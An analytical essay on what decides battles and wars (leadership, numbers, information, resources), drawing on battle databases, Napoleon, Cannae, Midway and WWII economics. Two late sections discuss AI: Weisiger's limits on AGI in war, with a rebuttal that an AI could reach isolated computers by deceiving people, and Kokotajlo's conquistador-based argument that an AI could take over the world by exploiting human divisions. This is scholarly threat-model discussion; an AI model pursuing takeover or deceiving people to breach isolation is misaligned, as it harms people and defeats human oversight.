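HERO later revised the data to correct errors and fill gaps. In *Combat History Analysis Study Effort (CHASE) Data Enhancement Study (CDES)*, Bader, Brinkerhoff and colleagues (1986) clarified whether "victory" in each engagement meant a clear-cut result or only that one side had accomplished its mission. They ran out of time and money before resolving about 200 reported inconsistencies, including some in the entries for how battles ended.

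### Better leaders or bigger armies

In *Predicting Battle Outcomes with Classification Trees*, Coban (2001) analysed 658 battles from a later version of the database. Attackers won 60 per cent of them, counting the 43 draws as successes for the defender. Coban simplified the historians' scores to show only which side, if either, had the advantage.

| Type of advantage | Attackers who won when they had it | Attackers who won when neither side had it | Attackers who won when the defender had it |
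|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 92% of 168 | 58% of 357 | 12% of 100 |
| Information about the enemy | 91% of 80 | 59% of 498 | 17% of 47 |
| Morale | 83% of 132 | 54% of 483 | 20% of 10 |
| Surprise | 79% of 156 | 55% of 455 | 0% of 14 |
| Training | 78% of 111 | 57% of 412 | 51% of 102 |

Numbers seem to matter far less than leadership. Attackers with more than 1.6 men for every defender won 65 per cent of the time, and those with 1.3 or fewer won 55 per cent. Attackers with at least three times the defender's strength, the traditional rule for a successful attack, still lost 31 per cent of their battles. Leadership had a correlation of 0.52 with victory, and force ratio only 0.13. Squaring these correlations shows that leadership accounts for 27 per cent of the variance in results and force ratio for less than 2 per cent.

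The most lopsided defeat in the data is the Battle of Plassey in 1757, in which a Bengali army outnumbered the British by more than sixteen to one and lost. The force ratio doesn't reflect the help the British had from Mir Jafar, who commanded a large part of the Bengali army but had secretly come to terms with them and kept his men out of the fighting.

### Judging a general by the result

The historians who scored leadership already knew who had won. If they judged a general to be good because he had won, their scores would predict victory even if leadership had no effect. Coban suspected that the historians tended to give advantages to the winner and to the attacker.

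The scores for training give some support to this suspicion. A historian can judge training partly from how long the troops had served and what they had practised, without knowing who won. The better-trained side won 64 per cent of the time, and the better-led side won 91 per cent. This gap could mean that leadership matters more than training, or that historians found leadership harder to judge separately from the result.

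A simple calculation shows how much the bias could matter. One side had better leadership in 268 battles and won 243 of them. If historians had simply assumed in half of these battles that the winner was better led, the better-led side would have won 81 per cent of the rest. If they had done so in four fifths, it would have won 53 per cent of the rest, hardly better than chance. The data don't show which case is closer to the truth.

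Coban also looked at the 25 battles that the better-led side lost. In nearly all of them, the winner had more men or the result was not clear-cut. This could be because numbers can make up for worse leadership, or because historians are more willing to forgive a general who lost to a larger army.

Coban used classification trees to test how well all the factors together could predict results. These trees sort battles through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the attacker had more than twice as many tanks as the defender. Trees that used only numbers, weapons and tactics made many mistakes. When he added the historians' judgments, the best tree was right 87 per cent of the time for battles of 1920 to 1945. By comparison, always predicting that the attacker would win would have been right for 62 per cent of the battles he set aside for testing from this period, and for 84 per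 cent of those with a clear-cut result.

He also built a tree that used only the share of its men that each side lost. It classified 78 per cent of all battles correctly, but it is no use for forecasting because nobody knows the losses until the battle is over. A leadership score that a historian gives after the battle may have the same defect.

The most useful question also changed over time. Coban built 533 trees, each from 125 consecutive battles. In trees built from the earliest battles, the first question was usually about leadership. Around the First World War it was usually about initiative, and from the Second World War onwards about tanks or air attacks. Trees built from earlier battles did poorly at predicting the battles of the Second World War, when both sides had new weapons and tactics. So a good estimate of how much leadership mattered in 1750 might be of little use for battles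 in 1950.

### Why numbers can look unimportant

A general usually has some choice about whether to fight. If his army is small, he is more likely to accept battle when he has better troops or a good plan, and will otherwise try to retreat. The small armies in battle records are therefore better than small armies in general, which makes numbers look less important than they are.

Coban's data contain a trace of this. Attackers with a larger advantage in numbers tended to have slightly worse leadership, with a correlation of −0.14 between the two. Holding leadership equal changes the apparent effect of numbers from a correlation of 0.13 to

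(0.13 + 0.52 × 0.14) / (1 − 0.14²) = 0.21

With this correction, the effect of numbers is about 60 per cent larger, though still less than half the effect of leadership. The correction accounts for only one of the things a general considers before fighting, and it depends on leadership scores that may be biased.

Rotte and Schmidt (2002), in *On the Production of Victory*, estimated how troops, leadership, morale and surprise, among other factors, contributed to victory, much as economists estimate how inputs contribute to a factory's output. Using battles from 1600 to 1973, they found that superior numbers remained crucial throughout the period, and that leadership, morale and surprise continued to matter despite great changes in weapons. This method measures the value of numbers better than a simple correlation does, because it compares armies that are alike in other respects. But it can't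 remove historians' bias towards the winner from the scores for leadership and morale.

Several earlier studies had found that troop numbers explained little about who won. As Hickman recounts, Willard examined 1,088 battles from 1618 to 1905 and concluded that force ratio did not explain their outcomes. Fain reached a similar conclusion about 60 engagements in Italy in the Second World War. Clark divided 618 major battles from all of recorded history into eight periods and found that the larger army usually won only in the twentieth century.

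Hickman blames such results partly on researchers' preference for famous battles. A major battle often requires both commanders to believe they have a chance, but a patrol that runs into a regiment may have no time to withdraw. Studies that include small fights should therefore show a larger effect of numbers.

### What Napoleon was worth

Hickman tested this with 945 engagements between France and its enemies from 1792 to 1815, including sieges, raids and skirmishes. The French won slightly fewer than half. On average, they had 4.2 men for every enemy soldier in the engagements they won and 1.3 in those they lost.

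He then estimated the effect of numbers while holding other factors constant, such as whether Napoleon was in command and whether the fighting was in Spain, Portugal or Russia. His model uses the odds of winning, meaning the chance of winning divided by the chance of not winning. Each increase of 1 in the ratio of French to enemy soldiers multiplied the odds by 1.29, and Napoleon's command multiplied them by 5. The last column applies these figures to an engagement that would otherwise be even.

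| Change | Odds of French victory multiplied by | Chance of French victory |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many French as enemy soldiers | 1.3 | 56% |
| Three times as many | 1.7 | 63% |
| Napoleon in command | 5.0 | 83% |

Taken literally, the statistics imply that Napoleon was worth as much to an army as growing from the enemy's size to more than seven times that size. For a French army of 40,000 facing an equal enemy, that would be about 250,000 extra men, or about six times Wellington's estimate that Napoleon was worth 40,000.

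The comparison is so favourable to Napoleon partly because of how Hickman measured numbers. His model gives an increase from 1:1 to 2:1 the same value as one from 10:1 to 11:1, though the tenth extra battalion surely helps less than the first. A French force outnumbered ten to one has a ratio of 0.1, only 0.9 below that of an equal fight, so the model gives it a 44 per cent chance of winning an engagement that would be even at equal numbers. Using the logarithm of the ratio would have avoided both problems and would probably have made numbers look more valuable.

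The estimate for Napoleon is also uncertain. Allowing for sampling error, his presence could have multiplied the odds by about 2.7 to 9.4. Hickman compares battles with and without Napoleon in command, but Napoleon often led the best troops in the main French army. As ruler of France, he could also choose which campaigns to lead and which to leave to his marshals. Some of the apparent effect of his mind may therefore be due to better troops or his choice of battles.

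Hickman says the whole model explains only about 6 per cent of the variation in results. The figure is a pseudo R-square, which measures how much the model improves on a constant forecast and is not strictly a share of variance. But it does mean that someone who knew the numbers and whether Napoleon was present would still have predicted the results of many engagements wrongly.

Lotzin had tried to measure Napoleon's value directly, starting from Wellington's remark. He used 158 major battles from the same chronicle Hickman later used, so the two studies are not independent. According to Hickman, Lotzin found that Napoleon's presence doubled the French odds for every 17,000 French soldiers present. In an otherwise even battle, this gives the French a 67 per cent chance of winning with 17,000 men, 80 per cent with 34,000 and 94 per cent with 68,000.

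In Lotzin's estimate, Napoleon's value grew with the size of his army, whereas Wellington described it as a fixed bonus. Lotzin's version makes sense if a commander's decisions affect everyone under him.

However, the rule can't hold for very large armies. Napoleon had 160,000 men at Leipzig by Clausewitz's count, so the rule implies that his presence multiplied the French odds of winning by nearly 700. That would have raised a 1 per cent chance of victory to 87 per cent, yet he lost. An army of that size was also much harder to control, since a commander on horseback could see only part of the field and had to send most orders by messenger.

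Historians' ratings of a general may be influenced by knowing whether he won. Judging him by his record before the battle avoids this problem, because the result can't have affected that record. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton did this in *Land Battles, Generals, and Armies*, a 1980 study of 300 land battles. Generals with more experience and longer runs of victories were more likely to win. But a general with a good army may keep winning because of the army, so his record isn't a pure measure of his skill either.

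### Dupuy's measure of fighting quality

Dupuy tried to measure the quality of whole armies. He first calculated each side's combat power by giving every weapon a score, adding the scores together and adjusting the total for circumstances such as terrain and defensive positions. He then scored what each side achieved, based on casualties, ground gained or held, and whether it accomplished its mission. An army that achieved more than its combat power predicted had a high combat effectiveness value. In simplified form,

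combat effectiveness value = ratio of results / ratio of combat power

An army that achieves 1.2 times as much as an opponent with equal combat power has a value of 1.2. Dupuy concluded that German ground forces in the Second World War were, on average, about 20 per cent more effective than the British and Americans they fought.

The value of 1.2 is what remains after the analyst has accounted for the weapons and circumstances. It includes training, leadership, morale and supply, as well as any error in the count. Suppose the analyst has overestimated the German guns, and the correct figure lowers German combat power from 100 to 80 per cent of the enemy's. The same battlefield result then gives the Germans a value of 1.2/0.8, or 1.5.

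The Swedish military historian Niklas Zetterling found a mistake of this kind in HERO's data on Italy. For three simultaneous engagements near Salerno in September 1943, the database gave the Germans 100 heavy guns and rocket launchers on top of a division's normal artillery. That would have required more than five extra battalions, while a German division usually had the support of one at most. A German map showed only one such unit south of Rome at the time. Zetterling concluded that HERO had assumed each corps had its own artillery and had roughly doubled the German artillery in the engagements of September and October. Correcting this would make the German troops look even more effective.

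In *Response To "CEV Calculations in Italy, 1943"*, Lawrence (1997) accepted the criticism but pointed out an error in the other direction. The Germans did not count lightly wounded soldiers who returned to duty from a division's own aid station, while the British and Americans did. German reports therefore left out about 17 to 20 per cent of the casualties the Allies would have counted. Correcting this would lower the German value by less than 20 per cent, because casualties are only one of the three parts of the result.

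Zetterling and Lawrence both distrusted the score for accomplishing a mission, which depends on an analyst's judgment. In January 1944 the US 36th Infantry Division failed to cross the Rapido river in Italy, but its orders may have been impossible to carry out. If so, a low score would reflect its superiors' decision rather than the soldiers' performance. Zetterling thought the side losing a war was more likely to give its troops such orders, which would make German troops look worse in the last two years of the war.

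Ammunition supply also complicates the comparison. American 155 mm howitzers in Normandy fired about 28 rounds a day in July 1944, while a German study of the war in Russia gave 12 to 15 for a similar gun. Dupuy's method counted guns but not shells, so differences in shell supply affected the effectiveness value. If the Germans had fewer shells per gun, they may have been better soldiers than their value suggests. Multiplying the guns by the rounds they fired wouldn't correct this, because power doesn't rise in proportion to the number of shells.

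An effectiveness value also doesn't explain the battle used to calculate it. In some of The Dupuy Institute's later tests, the model reproduced the historical result only after analysts had entered a higher value for one side. A fairer test is to calculate the value from some battles and use it to predict others.

### Test scores in a simulated air battle

Evidence on individual soldiers' cognitive ability is easier to find, because modern armies test their recruits. Bruce Orvis, Michael Childress and Michael Polich studied operators of the Patriot air-defence system for the research organisation RAND in 1992. They compared how the operators performed against simulated attacks with their scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which measures verbal and mathematical ability.

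Operators with higher scores defended better. The US forces group scores into broad categories, and moving up one category made at least as much difference as another year of experience. This is a rare comparison between ability and practice in a military task. Everyone had the same equipment, so better equipment can't explain the difference.

Unlike a real enemy, a simulated raid doesn't adapt to the operator, so the study is better evidence about making fast, correct decisions under pressure than about outwitting an opponent. It also covers only one small part of a war. Better operators may save a base from bombers without affecting whether the army around it has enough food or fuel.

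### From battles to wars

A country can win most of its battles and still lose a war. In Hickman's data, French forces did better in Spain and Portugal than the other factors in his model predict, yet eventually lost the war there. Studies of wars and international disputes therefore usually compare the resources of whole countries rather than those of individual armies.

The standard measure of national power is the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a country's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military personnel and military spending. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel (2019) found that comparing two countries' scores predicted the outcome of a military dispute between them barely better than guessing.

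Resources may still matter considerably. Carroll and Kenkel used machine learning to combine the same data more flexibly, and their predictions improved greatly. A simple average gives steel the same weight in 1850 and 2000, and it can hide the difference between a country with a large army and one with many factories. Weaker countries may also give in before a dispute becomes serious, in which case the index's correct predictions would never be counted.

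*Air superiority and battlefield victory* (2020) found that in conventional wars between 1932 and 2003, the side that controlled the air in the decisive battle was more likely to win both the battle and the war. Air superiority predicted the winner of a war better than other well-known factors. But a country has to fight for air superiority, and may gain it because it has more aircraft, better pilots or an enemy that is already collapsing, so the effect of air superiority combines resources with skill.

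In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that the way an army uses its forces matters more than how many troops or how much advanced equipment it has. Since the First World War, firepower has been so deadly that soldiers in the open die quickly. Armies survive by spreading out, using cover, and firing artillery and other weapons to keep the enemy under cover while small groups advance. Defenders place their troops in depth and keep reserves behind them. An army that can do all this may hold out against a larger or better-equipped one.

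Biddle attributes a large role to skill, but mostly to the skill of organisations. Thousands of junior officers have to make sensible decisions without waiting for orders, which takes years of training and some trust from their superiors. A brilliant general who took command of a badly trained army could not quickly give it these abilities. Politics can also be an obstacle, since a ruler who fears a coup may not want capable officers acting on their own.

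### When the enemy adapts

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, uses similar reasoning to question how much a very intelligent machine could achieve in war. His *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) considers AI that matches or exceeds people at general reasoning. He expects such AI to give its owner real military advantages, but smaller ones than many people assume, because enemies adapt.

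Part of his argument comes from game theory. Competent opponents avoid being predictable, so no plan works every time, and even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of its contests. Weisiger's example is the German attack on France in 1940, which succeeded but could have ended in disaster if the Allies had understood it sooner. A better planner might have found the plan with the best odds, but that plan could still have failed.

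He makes a similar argument about weapons. In Ukraine, each side has responded to the other's drones with jamming and nets, and any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes an obvious target. An army with excellent AI would therefore need a constant supply of new equipment, and the speed of its factories would limit what it could do. Against dug-in defenders with plenty of firepower, the AI might find the plan with the fewest losses, but those losses could still be very heavy.

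The game-theoretic part is weaker than it looks. Randomising fully protects a player only if they know the equilibrium strategy and can carry it out. Even students playing Colonel Blotto for money repeated themselves too often. A side can also lose often and still win a war, because repetition favours the stronger side and an early victory often makes the next one easier.

Adaptation also takes intelligence. Russia and Ukraine can keep countering each other's innovations because they notice and copy them at roughly similar speeds. If one side needed a week to counter an innovation and the other needed six months, the slower side would spend most of the war fighting with outdated methods. Weisiger discusses the speed of an AI system mainly on the battlefield, where supply limits it, and says less about how quickly it could design the next weapon or tactic. His examples also come from wars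 between humans, whose abilities differ much less than those of the two sides he imagines.

Weisiger also overstates his case when he says that an AI system would have no reliable way into a computer disconnected from outside networks. The Stuxnet program reached Iran's isolated uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz in the late 2000s, probably on portable drives that people carried in. Isolation makes an attack slower and less certain to succeed, but it doesn't rule one out, particularly if the attacker is good at deceiving people.

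Better reasoning would help less with the obstacles Weisiger describes in nuclear war and occupation. If one surviving missile can destroy a city, a planner who expects to find 99 of 100 missiles still has good reason not to attack. Weisiger also argues that a lack of military strength was not why the United States failed to impose the governments it wanted in Afghanistan and Iraq. He thinks that no message, however worded, would persuade people to act against their core interests, and that people who suspected a machine had written it might resist more fiercely. A more intelligent occupier might understand this sooner and choose a more modest aim.

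## Four historical cases: Mexico and Peru, Hannibal, Midway and the Second World War

Statistics on hundreds of battles leave out most of what the commanders knew and their reasons for acting. A historian who studies one campaign can often reconstruct both, and can sometimes tell whether the winner reasoned better or just knew more.

One case can prove that something is possible, such as a small army beating a large one by surrounding it, but it can't show how often the method works, partly because people remember the armies that succeeded. In *Was There Something Unique to the Japanese That Lost Them the Battle*, the historian James Levy (2014) admits that historians badly want to identify what brings victory and are not very good at it. At best, he writes, they can state the obvious, such as that it is good to have better-trained troops.

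### Mexico

In April 1519, Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, including more than 200,000 in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. The city fell in August 1521.

In a 2020 essay for the research project AI Impacts, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used this conquest and two others to argue that a small group can sometimes conquer a large part of the world quickly, even if its technology and cunning are only somewhat better than its opponents'. He gives very different figures for the start and end of the campaign.

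| | Cortés's side | Aztec side |
|---|---|---|
| Landing, 1519 | About 500 Spaniards | An empire of several million |
| Final assault, 1521 | About 1,000 Spaniards, 80,000–200,000 local allies, 13 boats | 80,000–300,000 warriors, 400 boats |

By the final assault, the Spaniards made up only about 1 per cent of the attacking army, and the two sides were probably similar in size. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall emphasises the Spaniards' native allies and argues that native people saw the conquest as a civil war of their own, in which the Spaniards had an important but secondary role. Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004) criticises Restall for sometimes attacking myths that few of his readers still believed, but this is an objection to the novelty of his argument rather than its truth.

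Kokotajlo counts winning allies as part of Cortés's cunning, but the allies had their own reasons for fighting. Tlaxcala, an independent state, had been at war with the Aztecs for decades. When the Spaniards fled Tenochtitlan with heavy losses in the summer of 1520 and reached Tlaxcala, some leaders there wanted to side with the Aztecs against them. The other leaders prevailed, and their decision may have mattered more than any Cortés made. Tlaxcala got rid of its main enemy, although the Spaniards later broke their treaties and took control of the whole region.

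Cortés was also lucky. His expedition was illegal, and the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice as large to arrest him. Cortés surprised it, defeated it and recruited the survivors. The same force apparently brought smallpox to Mexico.

People disagree about how much the smallpox mattered. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay argued that disease had made the native societies easy to conquer before Cortés arrived. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox came only after Cortés landed, that it struck his allies too, and that he still had to fight his way into the city against a huge army. If the disease had killed the same fraction of both armies, the ratio of their strengths would not have changed. But most of the Spaniards had some immunity, so the disease made them a larger part of the alliance. It also killed the emperor Cuitláhuac, who had taken power as the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out and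 had ruled for less than three months.

Horses, steel and guns gave the Spaniards an advantage in most fights. Restall accepts that weapons mattered. But according to SuperSummary, a study guide to his book, he calls the idea that "weaponry explains everything" a modern version of the old myth of European superiority. He prefers to explain the conquest by a combination of five factors, the first of which is epidemic disease.

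### Peru and the question of intelligence

Francisco Pizarro had only 168 soldiers when he entered the larger Inca empire in 1532. An epidemic had struck the empire, and the brothers Atahualpa and Huáscar had just fought a civil war for the throne. Atahualpa, the winner, agreed to meet the Spaniards in the town of Cajamarca and left most of his army outside. Pizarro's men ambushed Atahualpa's attendants and took him prisoner. His generals did not attack, probably because they feared the Spaniards would kill him.

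Pizarro presumably knew how Cortés had used a captive emperor, but Atahualpa had probably heard nothing about Mexico. He knew that the Spaniards were few and that his own army had just won a war, so he could reasonably think they would not dare to seize him. A cleverer ruler with the same information might have made the same mistake.

The Incas fought much more effectively once they knew the Spaniards better. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and led a rebellion that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. He failed to retake the capital, Cuzco, and his followers gradually gave up. His early success suggests that the Incas had mainly lacked experience of this enemy, not the ability to reason about it.

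Kokotajlo doesn't think the Spaniards were naturally more intelligent either. He says it would be too great a coincidence for one small region to produce so many exceptional commanders at once. He also doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and expert training in using it could have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country better. In his view, the Spaniards' remaining advantage was the cunning they had gained from conquering islands and learning from one another's expeditions. The two conquests are therefore evidence about playing skill and information, but provide almost none about differences in cognitive ability.

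Kokotajlo chose his third example partly to rule out disease as the main explanation. From 1506 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque pursued a plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did, and no epidemic helped him. But he needed only ports that his ships could reach, not whole empires, and local allies were again crucial. Kokotajlo says Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513, which overstates his success, since he failed to take Aden that year.

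Kokotajlo also denies that he picked unusual successes, because he thinks the conquistadors had few failures. Some of their expeditions did fail badly. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom only four survived.

From these cases, Kokotajlo concludes that an AI system could take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading history books had not changed his overall opinion. The conquests show that a small group can come to rule a far larger population by exploiting its divisions. But by his account, the conquistadors' cunning came from experience, and he expects that an AI system would have no experience of conquest. He suggests that greater intelligence might serve instead, which may be true, but the cases of Cortés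 and Pizarro don't show it.

### Hannibal at Cannae

Hannibal, the Carthaginian general who invaded Italy in 218 BC, is a better example of a commander's intelligence making up for a lack of men. Two years later, at Cannae, he destroyed a much larger Roman army. Polybius gives the numbers in *The Battle of Cannae, 216 BCE*.

| | Rome | Hannibal |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Cavalry | Just over 6,000 | 10,000 |
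| Killed | About 70,000 infantry and most of the cavalry | About 5,700 |

Hannibal placed his Celtic and Iberian infantry in the centre, in a thin line that curved towards the Romans, with heavily armed Libyans on either side. The Romans had packed their men into an unusually deep formation. They pushed Hannibal's centre back and followed it so eagerly that they advanced between the two groups of Libyans, who turned inwards and attacked their flanks. Meanwhile, Hannibal's cavalry had destroyed the Roman horsemen by the river. It rode across to help drive off the cavalry on the other wing, then charged the Roman infantry from behind.

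If everyone had been able to fight at once, then by the square law Hannibal's soldiers would have needed to be about three times as effective as the Romans. But the encirclement kept most Romans from fighting. A solid square of 70,000 men, about 265 on each side, has only about 1,050 men on its edge. The real Roman army was not so neat, but most of its soldiers still could not reach an enemy, so their numbers were of little use.

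The plan also depended on Hannibal's advantage in one resource, cavalry. Polybius attributes the victory mainly to it, and concludes that it is better to have half the enemy's infantry and superior cavalry than to be equal in both. If Hannibal had had 6,000 horsemen against 10,000, he might have seen the same opportunity and been unable to use it.

The Romans helped Hannibal by accepting battle on open ground. Polybius says that one consul, Aemilius, wanted to move somewhere less suitable for cavalry. The other, Terentius Varro, was inexperienced and eager to fight, and because the two commanded on alternate days, he could order the attack when his turn came. But Polybius was a close friend of Aemilius's grandson, so he had a motive to blame Varro. And the Senate had already decided that the army should fight.

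His casualty figures are doubtful too. He counts 70,000 infantry killed, 10,000 captured and 3,000 escaped, which adds up to 83,000 from an infantry of 80,000. The Roman historian Livy put the dead at about 48,000. Either figure would make Cannae one of the worst defeats in Roman history.

### How Rome survived

Hannibal, like Napoleon, won great battles but lost the war. In 225 BC, Rome and its allies had listed more than 700,000 infantry and 70,000 cavalry as available. Even if Polybius's figures for Cannae are right, Rome lost about a tenth of that total there. Hannibal had arrived in Italy with roughly 20,000 men and could not easily replace his veterans.

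After Cannae, the Romans avoided major battles with Hannibal whenever they could. They protected their allies and slowly retook the cities that had joined him. According to Dickinson College Commentaries' *Second Punic War (218-201 BC)*, Rome kept between four and seven armies of two legions each in Italy every year from 215 to 205 BC. In 212 BC, Rome had 25 legions and a large fleet, with more than 200,000 men. Hannibal could march against any one of the armies in Italy, but the others could then attack the towns he had left behind.

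Refusing battle was also a strategic decision, and probably a better one than any Hannibal made after Cannae. Fabius Maximus had used the same approach the year before Cannae, but the Romans gave it up and returned to it only after losing another army. Few other states could have survived that loss, but Rome had enough men to lose several times and continue. By contrast, a general who can't survive a single defeat, and has an 80 per cent chance of winning each battle, has only a 33 per cent chance of winning five in a row.

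Ancient writers complained that Hannibal should have marched on Rome straight after Cannae. The historian Bret Devereaux, writing in acoup.blog's *Fireside Friday, May 15, 2026* (2026), answers that Hannibal did not take the city because he couldn't. *The Limits of Brilliance* likewise finds the main causes of his defeat outside the battlefield: the Romans harassed his army and deprived it of supplies, and too few Italian communities joined him. His failure was therefore partly one of judgment, since his strategy apparently relied on Rome's allies deserting it after a few defeats. The idea was not foolish, since several important allies, including Capua, did desert.

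Manpower doesn't fully explain Rome's victory over Hannibal either. At Zama in 202 BC, the Roman general Scipio beat him with the help of superior cavalry, much of it supplied by a Numidian king who had changed sides. Rome's manpower had let it keep fighting for the fourteen years it took to find a commander and an ally good enough to win that battle.

### Midway and the value of a broken code

The effect of information is easier to separate from the effects of reasoning and luck in the Battle of Midway, fought in June 1942. Admiral Yamamoto, who commanded the Japanese fleet, planned to attack the American base on Midway, a small atoll in the Pacific, and destroy the American aircraft carriers when they came to defend it. He had far more ships than the Americans, but he divided them into groups too far apart to support one another.

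| | Japan, main carrier force | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 4 | 3 |
| Aircraft on carriers | About 250 | About 230 |
| Aircraft based on Midway | None | More than 100 |

The sides were therefore close to equal where they fought. According to HistoryNet's *Midway Inquest*, Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully's book *Shattered Sword* showed that the odds were much more even than in the usual story of a heroic underdog.

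The Americans knew about the plan because a team of codebreakers at Pearl Harbor, led by Joseph Rochefort, could read parts of the main Japanese naval code. The messages mentioned a target called "AF". Rochefort's team believed this was Midway, but some officers in Washington were not convinced. The Americans therefore had Midway report by uncoded radio that its water plant had broken down. Soon afterwards, a Japanese message reported that AF was short of fresh water.

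Admiral Nimitz, the American commander in the Pacific, trusted the codebreakers and placed his three carriers northeast of Midway. His intelligence officer predicted where and when search planes would find the Japanese carriers, and Nimitz later told him his prediction was off by only five miles, five degrees and five minutes. Vice Admiral Nagumo, who led the Japanese carriers, did not know that any American carriers were nearby until his attack on Midway had begun.

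To judge whether better information or better reasoning made the difference, one can ask what the loser would have done if someone had told him the missing fact. If Nagumo had known the night before that three carriers were waiting for him, he would surely have searched for them more thoroughly and kept more aircraft ready to attack ships. He could have made those decisions without reasoning any better. The Americans did need good reasoning to get their own information, because Rochefort's team had to reconstruct the code from fragments and design a test of their guess. The codebreakers did this weeks before the battle, and the admirals received the result.

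The Americans had also made better use of damaged resources. *Yorktown*, one of their three carriers, had been badly damaged in May, but dockyard workers patched it up in about three days. The Japanese carrier *Zuikaku* was undamaged but had lost many of its aircraft, and the navy left it at home instead of giving it aircraft from another ship. If both navies had decided differently, Nagumo would have had five carriers against two.

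### How lucky were the dive-bombers?

For several hours on the morning of 4 June, American aircraft attacked Nagumo's carriers without hitting any of them. At about 10:25, dive-bombers from two American carriers struck at almost the same time and fatally damaged three of his four carriers. In the traditional account, which HistoryNet's review of *Shattered Sword* summarises, the dive-bombers arrived moments before the Japanese could launch an attack that would have won the battle.

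Parshall, Dickson and Tully (2001), in *Doctrine Matters*, tested this by working out how long a launch took. Crews had to lift about 21 aircraft to the deck at roughly a minute each, position them, brief the pilots and warm up the engines for at least fifteen minutes. Some of these steps could overlap, so preparing the aircraft took about 40 minutes, and launching them took another five to ten. No defending fighter could land during that time. The records of Nagumo's flagship, *Akagi*, show no gap that long between fighter landings.

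| Time | *Akagi*'s flight deck |
|---|---|
| 09:32 | Launches five fighters |
| 09:45 | Launches three fighters |
| 09:51 | Lands two fighters |
| 10:10 | Lands three fighters |
| 10:25 | American dive-bombers hit the ship |
| 10:50 | Earliest time an attack could have been ready |
| 11:00 | Earliest time all its aircraft could have been in the air |

The official Japanese history also puts the attack aircraft in the hangars at 10:25. Nagumo was therefore more than half an hour from launching, not a few minutes. *Hiryu*, the one carrier that escaped the morning attack, did not have its attack in the air until 10:57, which supports the calculation. Parshall and colleagues were answering Dallas Isom, who had argued that Nagumo came so close to launching that every minute saved could have mattered.

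Earlier American attacks helped keep the Japanese flight decks busy. The Japanese fighters carried only 60 rounds for each cannon, so they often had to land for more ammunition, and Nagumo was unwilling to stop landing and relaunching them while the attacks continued. The failed American attacks therefore unintentionally delayed his own strike.

Luck still played a considerable part in the arrival of the dive-bombers. The group from the carrier *Enterprise* found empty sea where it had expected the Japanese, kept searching as its fuel ran down, and then followed a lone destroyer that was hurrying back to Nagumo's fleet. *Yorktown*'s dive-bombers happened to arrive from another direction at the same moment. Because of a mix-up, nearly all the *Enterprise* aircraft attacked one ship and only three went for *Akagi*, but one of their bombs hit and fatally damaged it. The Americans had bad luck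 too, since the dive-bombers from their third carrier never found the enemy.

Making many attempts increased the chance that one would succeed. If eight independent attacks each had a 15 per cent chance of doing serious damage, there would be a 73 per cent chance that at least one did so. The real attacks were neither equal nor independent, but the example shows why a victory can depend on luck in its details without being very unlikely overall. Nimitz got so many attempts partly because he knew where to send his aircraft. Parshall and colleagues think that Nagumo's defence nearly worked, and that a few more fighters in the air might have saved one of the three carriers.

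Wildenberg (2005), in *Midway*, attributes the American victory, once the forces had engaged, to better doctrine, meaning a navy's established methods of fighting. Doctrine also explains some of Nagumo's difficulties. He wanted one combined attack from all four carriers, and Japanese doctrine had no rule for what to do if an enemy was found within range while his armed and fuelled aircraft were still in their hangars. By 1944, the Japanese had a rule to immediately launch whatever was ready on deck. A very quick-thinking admiral might have improvised this in 1942, but an average one could have done it if the rule had already existed.

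Striking first mattered so much because carriers could destroy each other quickly. Military Strategy Magazine applies Lanchester's square law, while warning that weather, pilot skill and damage control all alter the result. If only carriers are counted and all are treated as equal, the law gives Japan a strength of 16 against the Americans' 9 before the morning attack, and 1 against 9 after it. *Hiryu*'s aircraft crippled *Yorktown* that afternoon, and American dive-bombers then destroyed *Hiryu*.

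### The Second World War as a contest of resources

Japan could not replace the four carriers it lost at Midway nearly as fast as the United States could build new ones. Many economic historians therefore believe that the Allies would have won the Pacific war even if they had lost the battle. Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, makes this argument for the war as a whole. He argues that skill mattered more until about the end of 1941, and that Germany and Japan repeatedly beat richer opponents during that period. After that, it became a war of attrition, and the size of each side's economy decided the outcome.

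His comparisons of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, depend heavily on which countries he includes.

| Comparison | Allied GDP for each 1 of Axis GDP |
|---|---|
| Britain and France against Germany, Italy and Japan, without colonies, 1938 | 0.7 |
| The two prewar alliances with their colonies, 1938 | 1.4 |
| The great powers in the coalitions of 1942, prewar GDP | 2.4 |
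| The same coalitions, 1941 | 2.0 |
| The same coalitions, 1944 | 3.3 |

The Allied advantage came largely from the United States and the Soviet Union, and both entered the war because the Axis attacked them. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. In December, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and Germany then declared war on the United States. Resources may have decided the war, but the Axis leaders' own decisions helped determine what resources they faced. Harrison says they did not expect their enemies to mobilise so vigorously. They also expected to exploit conquered territory fully, but incomes fell wherever they took over.

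The Allies turned their larger economies into an even larger advantage in weapons. These are Harrison's approximate ratios for production from 1942 to 1944.

| Type of weapon | Allied production for each 1 by the Axis |
|---|---|
| Rifles and combat aircraft | 2.5 |
| Guns and machine guns | 3 |
| Tanks, mortars and major warships | 5 |

By 1944, the Allies also had about twice as many soldiers. Harrison thinks that German and Japanese forces were skilled enough to have kept winning if the two sides had been equal in numbers. But the British and Americans built up a three-to-one advantage before they attacked in strength. If German units were about 20 per cent more effective, as Dupuy estimated, the effective advantage would still have been 2.5 to 1.

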